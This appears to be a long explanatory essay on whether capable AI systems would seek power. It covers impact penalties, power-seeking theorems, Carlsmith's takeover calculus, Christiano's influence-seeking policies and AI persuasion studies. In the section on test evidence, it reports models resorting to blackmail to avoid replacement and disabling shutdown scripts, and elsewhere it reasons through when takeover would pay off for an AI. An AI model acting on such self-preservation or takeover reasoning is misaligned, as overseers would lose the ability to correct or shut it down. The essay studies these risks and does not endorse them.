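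The usual solution is to compare what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent can then let the trees grow, because they would have grown anyway. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses this comparison to explain side effects and tests agents in a small game based on the puzzle Sokoban. The agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. If it takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable.

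Minimising an agent's empowerment is not a substitute for limiting its impact. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that the two don't correspond directly, and that minimising empowerment can create perverse incentives. Carla could reduce her future empowerment over the switches to zero by smashing the panel so that nobody could ever move them again, but this would do more damage than flipping all three.

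*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two penalties based on what an agent could do in future. Relative reachability penalises actions that make desirable states harder for the agent to reach. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that substantially change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

Suppose Erin, who controls one switch, gets the keys to the other two. Her average best reward rises from 0.58 to 0.89. If the other goals are the random rewards we used earlier, attainable utility preservation would measure an average change of about 0.31, even though no switch has moved. If she instead flips her own switch and can always flip it back, her abilities stay the same. Its penalty therefore restrains changes in power more directly than changes in the world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends the method by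 adjusting the strength of the penalty while the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee about how often violations occur.

A poorly designed penalty may also stop working when the agent becomes smarter. *Low impact* considers an AI that is penalised for every part of the world its actions affect. During training, its model of the world is small, and in that model some actions affect fewer things than others, so the penalty works. Later, the AI realises that every action slightly affects every particle its influence can ever reach. All actions now get the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects the AI's choices. The AI could be safe in training and become unsafe later, perhaps when it is already too intelligent to shut down. Measuring how strongly an action affects each thing might avoid this failure, but someone would still have to decide which effects matter.

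*Low impact agency* (2023) concludes that low impact is a promising route to safe AI in the medium term, but even defining it raises many theoretical and practical problems. Dmytry's agent is therefore a coherent possibility and a counterexample to the claim that better optimisation always produces larger effects. But developers would not get such an agent automatically by making an AI smarter.

### The tiger and the plank

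*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a forum essay, argues that strong optimisation is dangerous even in a system that isn't an agent. The "tiger" is the ability to find extremely good answers to general questions. An agent is only a means for this ability to do damage.

The essay describes a hypothetical language model that has no desires or memory and cannot plan for more than about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for something better, the model writes a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code.

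The model writes the program because this looks like a good way to get paperclips, not because it has a hidden goal of becoming an agent. If the user ran the program, it might crash or place a lot of unwanted orders. But in the worst case, copies of the model would detect that they were badly coordinated and write more programs to manage one another. They would store their results in a shared database and shut down less efficient copies. Together they would form a powerful, self-improving agent, although each part would be the same limited model.

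Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't solve the problem, because the model could suggest using another one. If the user asked for advice about factories instead, the model might design self-replicating nanotechnology. If the user asked only about existing technology, the model might improve computers so much that someone else could build a dangerous AI. The essay compares this to human history. People discovered DNA and nuclear physics while pursuing goals other than destroying humanity, but their discoveries made it possible to do so.

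In the comments, the essay's author wrote that agency is mainly a way to put power to use. Having goals doesn't make a dog dangerous, but a highly optimised system could bring people very close to danger even if it isn't an agent.

A commenter replied that most extremely optimised outputs are harmless. Their example was measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom, which might require dangerous capabilities but would produce only a number on a piece of paper. They concluded that the danger comes from the process of optimisation rather than its outputs.

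The author agreed that the number and a dumpling weighing exactly one kilogram were both safe, but attributed the measurement's safety to its narrow domain. The Newton–Raphson method, which solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess, is safe for the same reason. Optimising the speed of a baseball is different because the result can be much more extreme. A ball travelling fast enough would release deadly radiation when it hit the air.

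Another participant defended a more general claim. Human life depends on many conditions staying within narrow limits, such as the amount of oxygen in the air and the virulence of diseases. Strong optimisation for anything else would push some of these conditions to extremes, so if the world still looked fairly normal, nobody had optimised very hard.

A system can have a lot of optimisation power and little influence on the world. Someone who turns 100 coins heads up in a drawer scores 100 bits of optimisation, but the world outside the drawer stays the same. The argument that strong optimisation must change the world a lot treats a highly optimised world as if it were picked at random from all possible worlds, but an optimiser can arrange the coins and leave everything else alone.

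The participant's example was keeping the oxygen in the air at exactly 21.45600%. This would require planetary-scale machinery for the whole atmosphere, but only some laboratory equipment for the air in a sealed jar. The two results could be equally precise and, with a suitable choice of defaults, score the same number of bits. The difference in danger comes from how much of the world the goal covers and what it takes to achieve it.

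Agency and optimisation can each occur without the other. Flint counts a ball rolling into a valley as optimisation, though the ball isn't an agent, and Dovetail's cut-off maximiser is an agent that optimises nothing. A critic of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* called claims such as "agency is orthogonal to optimization power" clearly false on any reasonable definition. That goes too far if "orthogonal" means only that one can occur without the other. But the critic has a point if the claim is that agency makes no difference to how much a system can optimise, because an agent can respond to unexpected events in a way that a plan on paper can't.

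Whether a highly optimised answer is dangerous depends largely on what people or machines can do once they have it. Knowing the length of the plank gives a reader almost no new options, but a working design for self-replicating nanotechnology could give whoever read or stole it the power to kill everyone. In both cases the model has only produced text, which could be the best possible answer to the question it was given.

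The effect of an answer also depends on who carries it out. The user in the essay reads the paperclip program and decides not to run it, so nothing happens. If a company had connected the model to a computer that ran whatever the model wrote, nobody would have had the chance to refuse. The model would be no better at finding answers, but it would be in a more powerful position.

Whether the measurement is harmless similarly depends on how the AI obtains it, even though the output is still a number on a piece of paper. If the AI can only analyse photographs of the plank, the most it can do is calculate. If it can buy instruments and hire technicians, its search for a more accurate reading will affect other people. If it also controls the building, it could reduce vibration by stopping the lifts and locking everyone out.

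The wording of the goal matters too. An AI that has to measure the plank to the nearest millimetre can use a ruler and stop, but one that gets more credit for each extra decimal place always has a reason to improve its equipment. *Agents are dangerous* adds that if an agent's model of the world comes to include the agent itself, its own design becomes one of the things it can change. It could then improve the measurement by improving itself, if it had the access.

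## Does optimising well imply seeking power?

An AI rewarded for each extra decimal place in a measurement would benefit from better instruments, more money and control of the building. Many other goals would also give an AI reasons to seek resources and control, so some researchers expect capable AI systems to seek power whatever they are trying to achieve. In the best-known version of this idea, Bostrom (2012) argued that many kinds of intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these make success more likely across a wide range of goals and situations. His examples were survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that very intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power over people.

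Bostrom claims that power would be useful for many goals and that agents will therefore pursue it. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail.

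An agent that optimises well picks whichever of its options best serves its goal. This alone doesn't give it a reason to seek power, in the sense of having more options, but it gains one when today's choice determines what it can choose tomorrow. A position with more options is more likely to include a very good one, so a good planner may make an effort to reach it. Turner and Tarsney have both tried to work out how often this happens.

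### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues studied agents that always follow the best possible policy for their reward function. In a simple illustration of their argument, a robot can either switch itself off for good or walk into a hallway and then settle permanently in room A or room B. The robot is so patient that only where it ends up matters.

If being off is worth 5, room A is worth 3 and room B is worth 1, the robot switches itself off. But if we swap the values of being off and room A, it stays on. The same swap turns every reward function that favours switching off into one that favours staying on, so staying on is best for at least as many rearrangements of the values as switching off. In fact it is best for more of them, because if room B is worth the most, the robot stays on both before and after the swap. Of the six ways to assign the three values, the robot switches off in two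 and stays on in four. With 99 rooms instead of two, it would switch off in only one case out of 100.

Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result and apply one to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. An immediate death leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other endings open. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual scoring.

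The result depends on the robot's patience. If the robot cared only about the next moment, it would compare being off with standing in the hallway, and the number of rooms beyond the hallway would make no difference. Equally many rearrangements would then favour each option.

Turner and colleagues conjecture from these results that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They have not proved this, and they write that they don't yet understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others. They also caution that trained systems rarely find the best policy and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

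### The road through the village

POWER is the average of how well an agent could do across many possible goals. This definition does not guarantee that optimal agents seek POWER, as Turner and colleagues prove with a counterexample. The following journey gives the same figures.

A traveller can take one road to a village or another to a town. Roads also lead from the village to the town and from the town to a port. The traveller can settle for good in any of the three places but can't turn back. Their daily enjoyment in each place is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and they are very patient.

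From the village, the traveller can still settle in any of the three places, so the village's POWER is 3/4, the average value of the highest of three random numbers. From the town they can reach only two, so its POWER is 2/3. The north road therefore leads to more POWER. But the traveller should take it only if the village is their favourite place, which has a probability of 1/3. In the other 2/3 of cases, going through the village would mean spending a day somewhere worse.

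The village has more POWER because people who like it best gain a lot from being able to stay there, while the others lose only a day by passing through. But the traveller already knows which place they like best, so they have no reason to give anything up for options they won't use. An observer who doesn't know the traveller's preference may still regard the village as the more powerful position.

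### Agents that make mistakes

No real AI always finds the best policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) includes work with Prasad Tadepalli that extends the theorems to a wide range of other decision procedures. These procedures must be retargetable, which here means that changing their settings can change which outcomes they tend to bring about.

For example, a clumsy robot can switch itself off or settle in one of three rooms, and a setting determines which of these four outcomes it aims for. It achieves that outcome 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If it aims to switch off, it probably will. With any of the other three settings, it has a 90% chance of staying on. Three of the four settings therefore favour staying on, even though the robot misses its target 30% of the time. With nine rooms, nine of the ten settings would favour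 staying on.

A robot that switched itself off regardless of its settings would not be retargetable, so this argument wouldn't apply to it. But Turner notes that useful training processes often are retargetable. This makes sense, since developers want to train systems for different tasks. Turner also shows that the more power is at stake, the larger the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking.

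The extension makes the argument more realistic about ability but not about goals. It still counts settings, and developers don't choose settings by lottery.

### What an agent with random desires would do

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that its desires are random, so that we have no more reason to expect it to want one outcome than another. In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is seizing a power station.

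But Gallow finds three tendencies in more complicated decisions. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. An act that could lead to many different outcomes mixes good ones with bad ones, so its average value is rarely the highest of the available acts.

Sia also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can either choose between two outcomes, a and b, or first adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever outcome it prefers. The three possible results are a with the old desires, b with the old desires and a with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

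Finally, Sia tends to make choices that leave it more choices later. If someone offers it five different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one, the first prize has only a 1 in 5 chance of being its favourite. Sia will therefore turn down the first prize four times out of five.

Gallow shows that this last tendency, which may look like power-seeking, can even put Sia's survival at risk. Suppose that in each round of a game, Sia can stop and be safe, or play Russian roulette and go on to the next round if it survives. With ten rounds, there are eleven possible plans: stop in one of the ten rounds, or never stop. If Sia is equally likely to adopt any of these plans and sticks to it, there is a 10 in 11 chance that it will pull the trigger in the first round.

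The tendencies can also conflict. In a forum discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that more plans involve seeking power, but that these plans leave more to chance. Gallow had no idea which effect would be stronger in the decision under discussion.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to Bostrom. In his model, every rearrangement of an agent's utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, no set of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose one position over another if the first gives it everything the second does and something more.

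We can check this with a choice between a ticket valid only for Oslo and one valid for either Rome or Oslo. If travellers' preferences are random, half prefer Rome and take the flexible ticket. The other half prefer Oslo, so both tickets suit them equally well and they choose at random. Travellers therefore choose the flexible ticket 75% of the time.

Tarsney proves that an agent is practically certain to choose a position that expands its options in every direction. The larger campaign fund was an example, because it raised the chance of whichever policy the candidate favoured from 50% to 80%. Some agents will also take risks to get such a position. A candidate who cares only about one policy would accept up to a 37.5% risk of losing all chance of it to get the larger fund, because a 62.5% chance of getting an 80% chance is a 50% chance overall, the same as the candidate has without the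 larger fund.

Tarsney thinks these results give some support to the items on Bostrom's list. For example, if a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same outcomes as if it had been destroyed, survival gives it at least as many options as destruction. Money and computing power may expand its options in every direction, though he admits this is an idealisation.

The disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney depends partly on what counts as the same outcome. Gallow lets Sia care about which choices it makes as well as where they lead. Reaching Oslo on the restricted ticket is then a different outcome from reaching Oslo on the flexible one, so neither ticket offers everything the other does. If the three possible trips are equally likely to be the traveller's favourite, the traveller still usually chooses the flexible ticket, but two times out of three instead of three times out of four.

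An agent that cares about its own choices could also strongly dislike seeking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's desires, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. But he doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he accepts that they may predictably have values that discourage power-seeking.

Even for random goals, Tarsney expects the results to be informative mainly about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever one wants. If AI systems instead operate in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power is risky, the results may be of little help in predicting what they will do. But he points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent is inclined to seek power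 would be more than enough to worry about.

### Are an AI's goals anything like random?

Thorstad argues that we can learn very little about what an AI will want by counting goals. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with the two numbers swapped would rather rob her, but Thorstad could not easily have turned out like that. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements of the values will favour a crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one.

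Another objection is that the count depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Thorstad imagines replacing the robot's "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the robot can't leave. In each state, it might count sheep in a slightly different way. If there are 98 such states and two rooms, a patient robot's favourite state is in Dreamland under 98 out of 100 assignments of values. By the earlier reasoning, we should expect most robots to go there and stay.

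If that were true, developers could easily remove the danger by offering every AI a Dreamland. It is more natural to think that an intelligent robot would see that all the dreams are much the same and treat them as a single outcome. But then the number of states doesn't determine what the robot will do. We have to know which differences between states it cares about.

Defenders of the argument can reply that more goals probably concern differences in the outside world than differences in how sheep are counted. An AI trained to run a factory, cure a disease or win an election would have little use for Dreamland. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on what people train AI systems to do, not on the symmetry of the possible goals.

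The same issue arises for resources. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent can move resources between regions of a universe. The agent weights each region by how much it cares about what happens there. If the region where humans live has a weight of 0.2 and another has a weight of 1, each unit of resources moved out of the human region can produce a net gain of 0.8. If we swap the weights, the agent has just as strong a reason to move resources to the humans. Thorstad remarks that designers would naturally give the human region a large weight.

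That would be easy in the model, where values are a list of weights that someone can type in. But a trained neural network's values emerge from training, and they can differ from what the developers intended. One AI trained to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad thinks mistakes like this become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on more varied data. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why this would be wrong. Turner had already answered this kind of argument: an AI may know what people want without acting on it. The refusal shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do while working on a task of its own.

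Thorstad's other point is that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show that agents would want power enough to disempower humanity for it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if there were no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent that seeks POWER puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, but the theorems don't specify those goals, which may be benign, such as saving the whales.

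### Weighing takeover against the alternatives

In later work, Carlsmith asks when it would make sense for an AI to try to take over the world. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about some result in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

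If these conditions hold, whether the AI attempts a takeover depends on how much it likes its best peaceful alternative, how much it would value success, how much it objects to what it would have to do to succeed, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. An AI that values its peaceful alternative at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0 should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If its peaceful alternative is worth only 30, a 31% chance is enough. But if the alternative is worth 90 and the AI dislikes deceiving and harming people so much that a successful takeover would be worth only 85, it will never attempt one.

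Better planning can change the AI's decision by raising the chance that a takeover succeeds. In the first case, if a more capable version of the AI has a 95% chance of success instead of 60%, and nothing else changes, takeover becomes the better option. Giving the original AI control of a few data centres might have the same effect without improving its planning. Making the peaceful alternative more attractive could remove the motive for takeover without making the AI less capable.

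Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments usually assume an AI so capable that it could take over easily and in many different ways. The chance of failure then hardly matters, and if the AI objects to one method, it can use another. This explains how Bostrom could imagine that an AI with the goal of making at least one paperclip would take over the world to check that it had made one. Such a tiny benefit could justify a takeover only if the takeover had almost no downside. If taking over is difficult, or if the AI needs help from other AI systems with different goals, it is much less clear that the attempt would be worthwhile.

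### Training that selects for influence

In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a different route to power-seeking. Training in effect searches a huge number of possible policies for ones that perform well. Some of these policies may seek influence, by which Christiano means roughly what we have called power and position. An influence-seeking policy could perform very well in training, because developers give more responsibility to systems that do what they want. Training could therefore select it, and it could start to behave differently once it had enough influence.

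On this account, it is enough for the search to find influence-seeking policies and fail to remove them. Nobody has to predict what a perfectly rational agent with a random goal would do. Turner's dissertation includes a scenario in which AI agents trained together on many tasks come to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions, because these helped them perform well during training.

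A policy that performs well in order to gain influence need not perform better than one that simply aims to do the task. If both get the same score, training does not favour either, and the result depends on which one the search finds first. Christiano was concerned because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. But he also saw reason for hope, because training improves policies gradually and so may produce one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to gain by pretending.

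### Evidence from tests

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models seek power in practice. In 2025, Anthropic put models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies, where the models learned that someone planned to replace them. Many of the models sometimes resorted to blackmail to prevent this. In tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, some models working through maths problems disabled a script meant to shut them down, in some cases despite an instruction to allow the shutdown.

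These results make it harder to dismiss power-seeking as something only idealised agents would do. Some models wrote that what they were about to do was unethical and then did it, which supports Turner's point that understanding people's values is not the same as acting on them. But the researchers designed the scenarios to leave few good alternatives, and the models' behaviour varied a lot with the wording of the instructions. The tests show that models will sometimes protect their position when it is threatened, but not how often they would seek more power during ordinary work, or how much they would seek.

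### Goals, options and time

Optimising well leads an agent to seek power only if more power would help it achieve its goal. Gallow describes an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the milk, so the better this AI is at optimising, the more surely it will go straight to the shop. The agent must also have no other values, such as a strong aversion to deceiving people, that outweigh the benefits of power.

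An agent that optimises well will seek power only if it has some way to gain it and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Chess programs often place their pieces where they will have more moves available later, which is a kind of power-seeking within the game. More computer chips would also help a chess program win, but it can't get them by moving pieces on a board. A general-purpose AI with a bank account and internet access has many more ways to gain power, though it still has to weigh the consequences of getting caught.

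There must also be enough time for the agent to gain power and benefit from it. Consider two copies of the same AI that run advertising for a company. One has to choose the best slogan for this week from a list of ten, and it has no reason to want a bigger budget next year. The other has to maximise sales over ten years and can hire staff, sign contracts and negotiate its own budget, so it has reasons to build up reserves, make itself hard to replace and keep the managers from changing its goal. Both copies are equally good at optimising. If we improve both, the first will just choose better slogans, while the second will find cleverer ways to gain power.

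## Does greater intelligence bring greater power over people?

The advertising AI that has ten years to maximise sales has reasons to want a bigger budget, but its managers decide whether it gets one. It might persuade them, bypass them, or become so useful that they stop checking. In 2025 and 2026, writers on AI argued about how much intelligence helps an AI get power, which is a separate question from whether it wants power.

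### Stalin and the physicists

Patel's May 2026 essay makes both a point about what a word means and a forecast about AI, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

One objection to defining intelligence as just the ability to achieve your goals is that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He wanted an atomic bomb, for example, and Soviet physicists tested one in 1949. He didn't have to understand the physics, because he could order people who did to work on it. This is Hanson's 2008 objection applied to a dictator, and comparing people who have the same means answers it here too.

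Even with a better definition, we wouldn't know how much power an intelligent AI would gain. Patel judges this from what he sees among people. The most powerful are clever, but they aren't the best at abstract reasoning, and he suspects that extreme power is more closely correlated with height. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning, whereas real power depends more on authority and trust.

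He is right about authority, but the fact that physicists don't run the world is weaker evidence than it looks. If a person's power were the sum of four independent traits, such as intelligence, charisma, ambition and luck, and each followed the same bell curve, the most powerful person in a population of a million would have an IQ of about 136 on average. That is higher than 99% of people's, but about 7,500 people would still be cleverer. The cleverest person would hardly ever be the most powerful, even though intelligence counts for as much as any other trait.

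Comparisons among people also cover a narrow range of abilities. No politician has thought a thousand times faster than a rival or held ten thousand conversations at once. Human history is therefore weak evidence, for either side, about how a system with such advantages would fare.

### Copies and firms

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and thinks this is a better model than a single AI that outthinks everyone. He draws on Garett Jones's finding that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their own income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. Patel thinks this is because smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors.

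The national figures are poor evidence of causation, since rich countries can also afford the schooling and health care that raise test scores. Patel's other example is more convincing. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine, but he gained hardly any power from his skill and died in poverty. His work and that of many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

With AI, it may be harder to tell an individual from a group. A commenter under Patel's essay imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI working towards the same goals. Human groups have to combine people with different abilities, and power tends to go to whoever is best placed to direct the others. An AI with the right training might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and copies of it could serve as its workforce.

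Copies of an AI system could pool their authority as well as their skills. If a company lets each of 1,000 copies pay invoices of up to £500 without approval, the copies could together send out £500,000, although nobody meant to give any of them control of such a sum. Copies that can only chat can't pay invoices, however many there are. Copies also won't necessarily cooperate. Those that work for rival companies have conflicting instructions, and whether they would put a shared goal ahead of those instructions depends on what they learned in training.

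Patel's forecast isn't especially reassuring either. A firm that outcompeted all its rivals would have money, contracts and property, and it could get them without deceiving anybody. The danger would depend on whether its owners could still direct it.

### Power through technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Patel in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that power, rather than intelligence, is what matters when we analyse AI's effects. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and think people have gained it mainly through technology.

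In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone believes that a savanna-dweller who time-travelled to the present could predict elections. People today can do this because they have polls, data and training. AI is another tool that people can use, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

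Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing against what Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls the "superintelligence perspective". On this view, AI systems will soon do most of the work of improving AI, quickly become far more capable than any human, and transform the world shortly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. A better program for routing aircraft wouldn't change that until the institutions involved agreed to adopt it. Narayanan was still making this case in October 2026, in an episode of The Ezra Klein Show called *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

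*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a forum post written in reply, argues that people developed technology through intelligence. It replies to Patel that powerful people hire physicists because they can't do much to raise their own intelligence. On this account, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, because people also need courage and goals. The post argues that computers don't need courage, will have goals by default, and could hire both people and other AIs.

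The example of the hired physicists supports both sides. Employers pay for intelligence because it adds to their power, but the physicists don't get that power themselves. An AI that does a company's research is in the same position as the physicists. To be in the employer's position, it would need money of its own and people willing to work for it.

The post's other objection is that if we always count people and their AI together, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and argued for years that they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the human in such a team can do little better than defer to the machine,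 but they attribute this to speed and expect few other fields to be like chess. A human who adds nothing to the team's play can still resign the game or switch off the computer.

Modifying the environment is also different from having power over people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do a broad range of things, from "power-over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A vaccine gives people more power to live as they wish without making anyone obey anyone else. The history of technology therefore shows that humanity as a whole has gained power-to, but it doesn't show who will have power over whom once AI is common. Power over people needn't harm them. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit.

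Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Persuasion is the most direct way for a system with no authority to get people to do things, and researchers can measure it.

### Persuading people who have agreed to talk

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes. Participants in a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

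The human persuaders had every encouragement. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still won:

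| Persuaders | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, faster. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted their success better than the number of accurate ones. Writing more text and making more claims does not require a deeper understanding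 of people than a good debater has. But even with limits on length and speed, the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and people deploying it would not have to impose those limits.

In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

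This result is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it doesn't refute it. The AI clearly outperformed trained humans, and the participants gave up real money. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed tests with small charitable gifts, because people often give to charity willingly but might refuse to do something dangerous or ruinous. The 21 pence in this study is much less than directors would have to give up for an AI to take control of their company.

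The AI also depended on the researchers to find its audience of more than 1,500 people and give each of them a pound to donate. The canvassers in the policy experiment had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. An AI with enough computing power could hold that many at once, but only if 10,000 people were willing to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise warn that great persuasive ability doesn't imply limitless reach. They think the benefits could go to whoever can deploy the best systems, such as large companies and governments, or to the developers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities and campaign groups compete with richer rivals.

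The effects on opinion mostly wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Authority lasts longer than this. A president, for example, keeps command of the army without having to persuade it again every few months.

### Persuading people who haven't

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied persuasion in more ordinary conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot with web search, voice input and other usual features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

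For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

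Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the secret persuasion had a statistically significant effect, but only about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. The researchers had already added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page because they were worried about how few opportunities there were. When the chatbot did bring up basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

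But rarity explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who received the argument only because of the secret instructions, and it was still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a discussion of something else may be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

The models were skilled enough to persuade people. In a separate test, each of the two that ran the chatbot substantially changed people's opinions of basic income in one open conversation. But the researchers had provided listeners who were there to discuss the subject, and the models lacked such listeners in ordinary use.

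Secret persuasion also weakened the chatbot's position. People in the secret-persuasion group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that told its chatbot to try harder to persuade users would probably change more minds in each conversation, but more users would notice and some would leave.

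A determined company might still have more influence than the experiment suggests. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions restrained, didn't train the models to be more persuasive, and studied only one policy. But few Americans have firm opinions on that policy, so the effect might be smaller in a heated election. A small effect can also matter if it reaches enough people. If ten million voters used a company's chatbot and it really did move them by one percentage point, that would be 100,000 votes. Most of this influence would come from the size of the company's audience.

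### Taking access and being given it

An AI can also gain a better position through technical skill, without persuading anyone or having any authority. In tests the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, AI models broke into a well-secured simulated company network that nobody was actively defending.

This kind of access is more fragile than authority. An intruder can copy a company's files or send payments from its accounts, but employees won't knowingly take its orders, and the company can shut it out once someone notices. Still, brief access might be enough to do serious damage or to steal money that would buy a more lasting position.

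People might also hand over their influence to AI without any AI hacking or deceiving them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in this way, even if no AI ever tried to take it. The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well now largely because they depend on people. Around 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumers, who get most of their money by working, do about 70% of the spending. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even dictators a reason to educate the population and keep its support. Harmful ideologies need followers, so they die out if they harm their followers too much.

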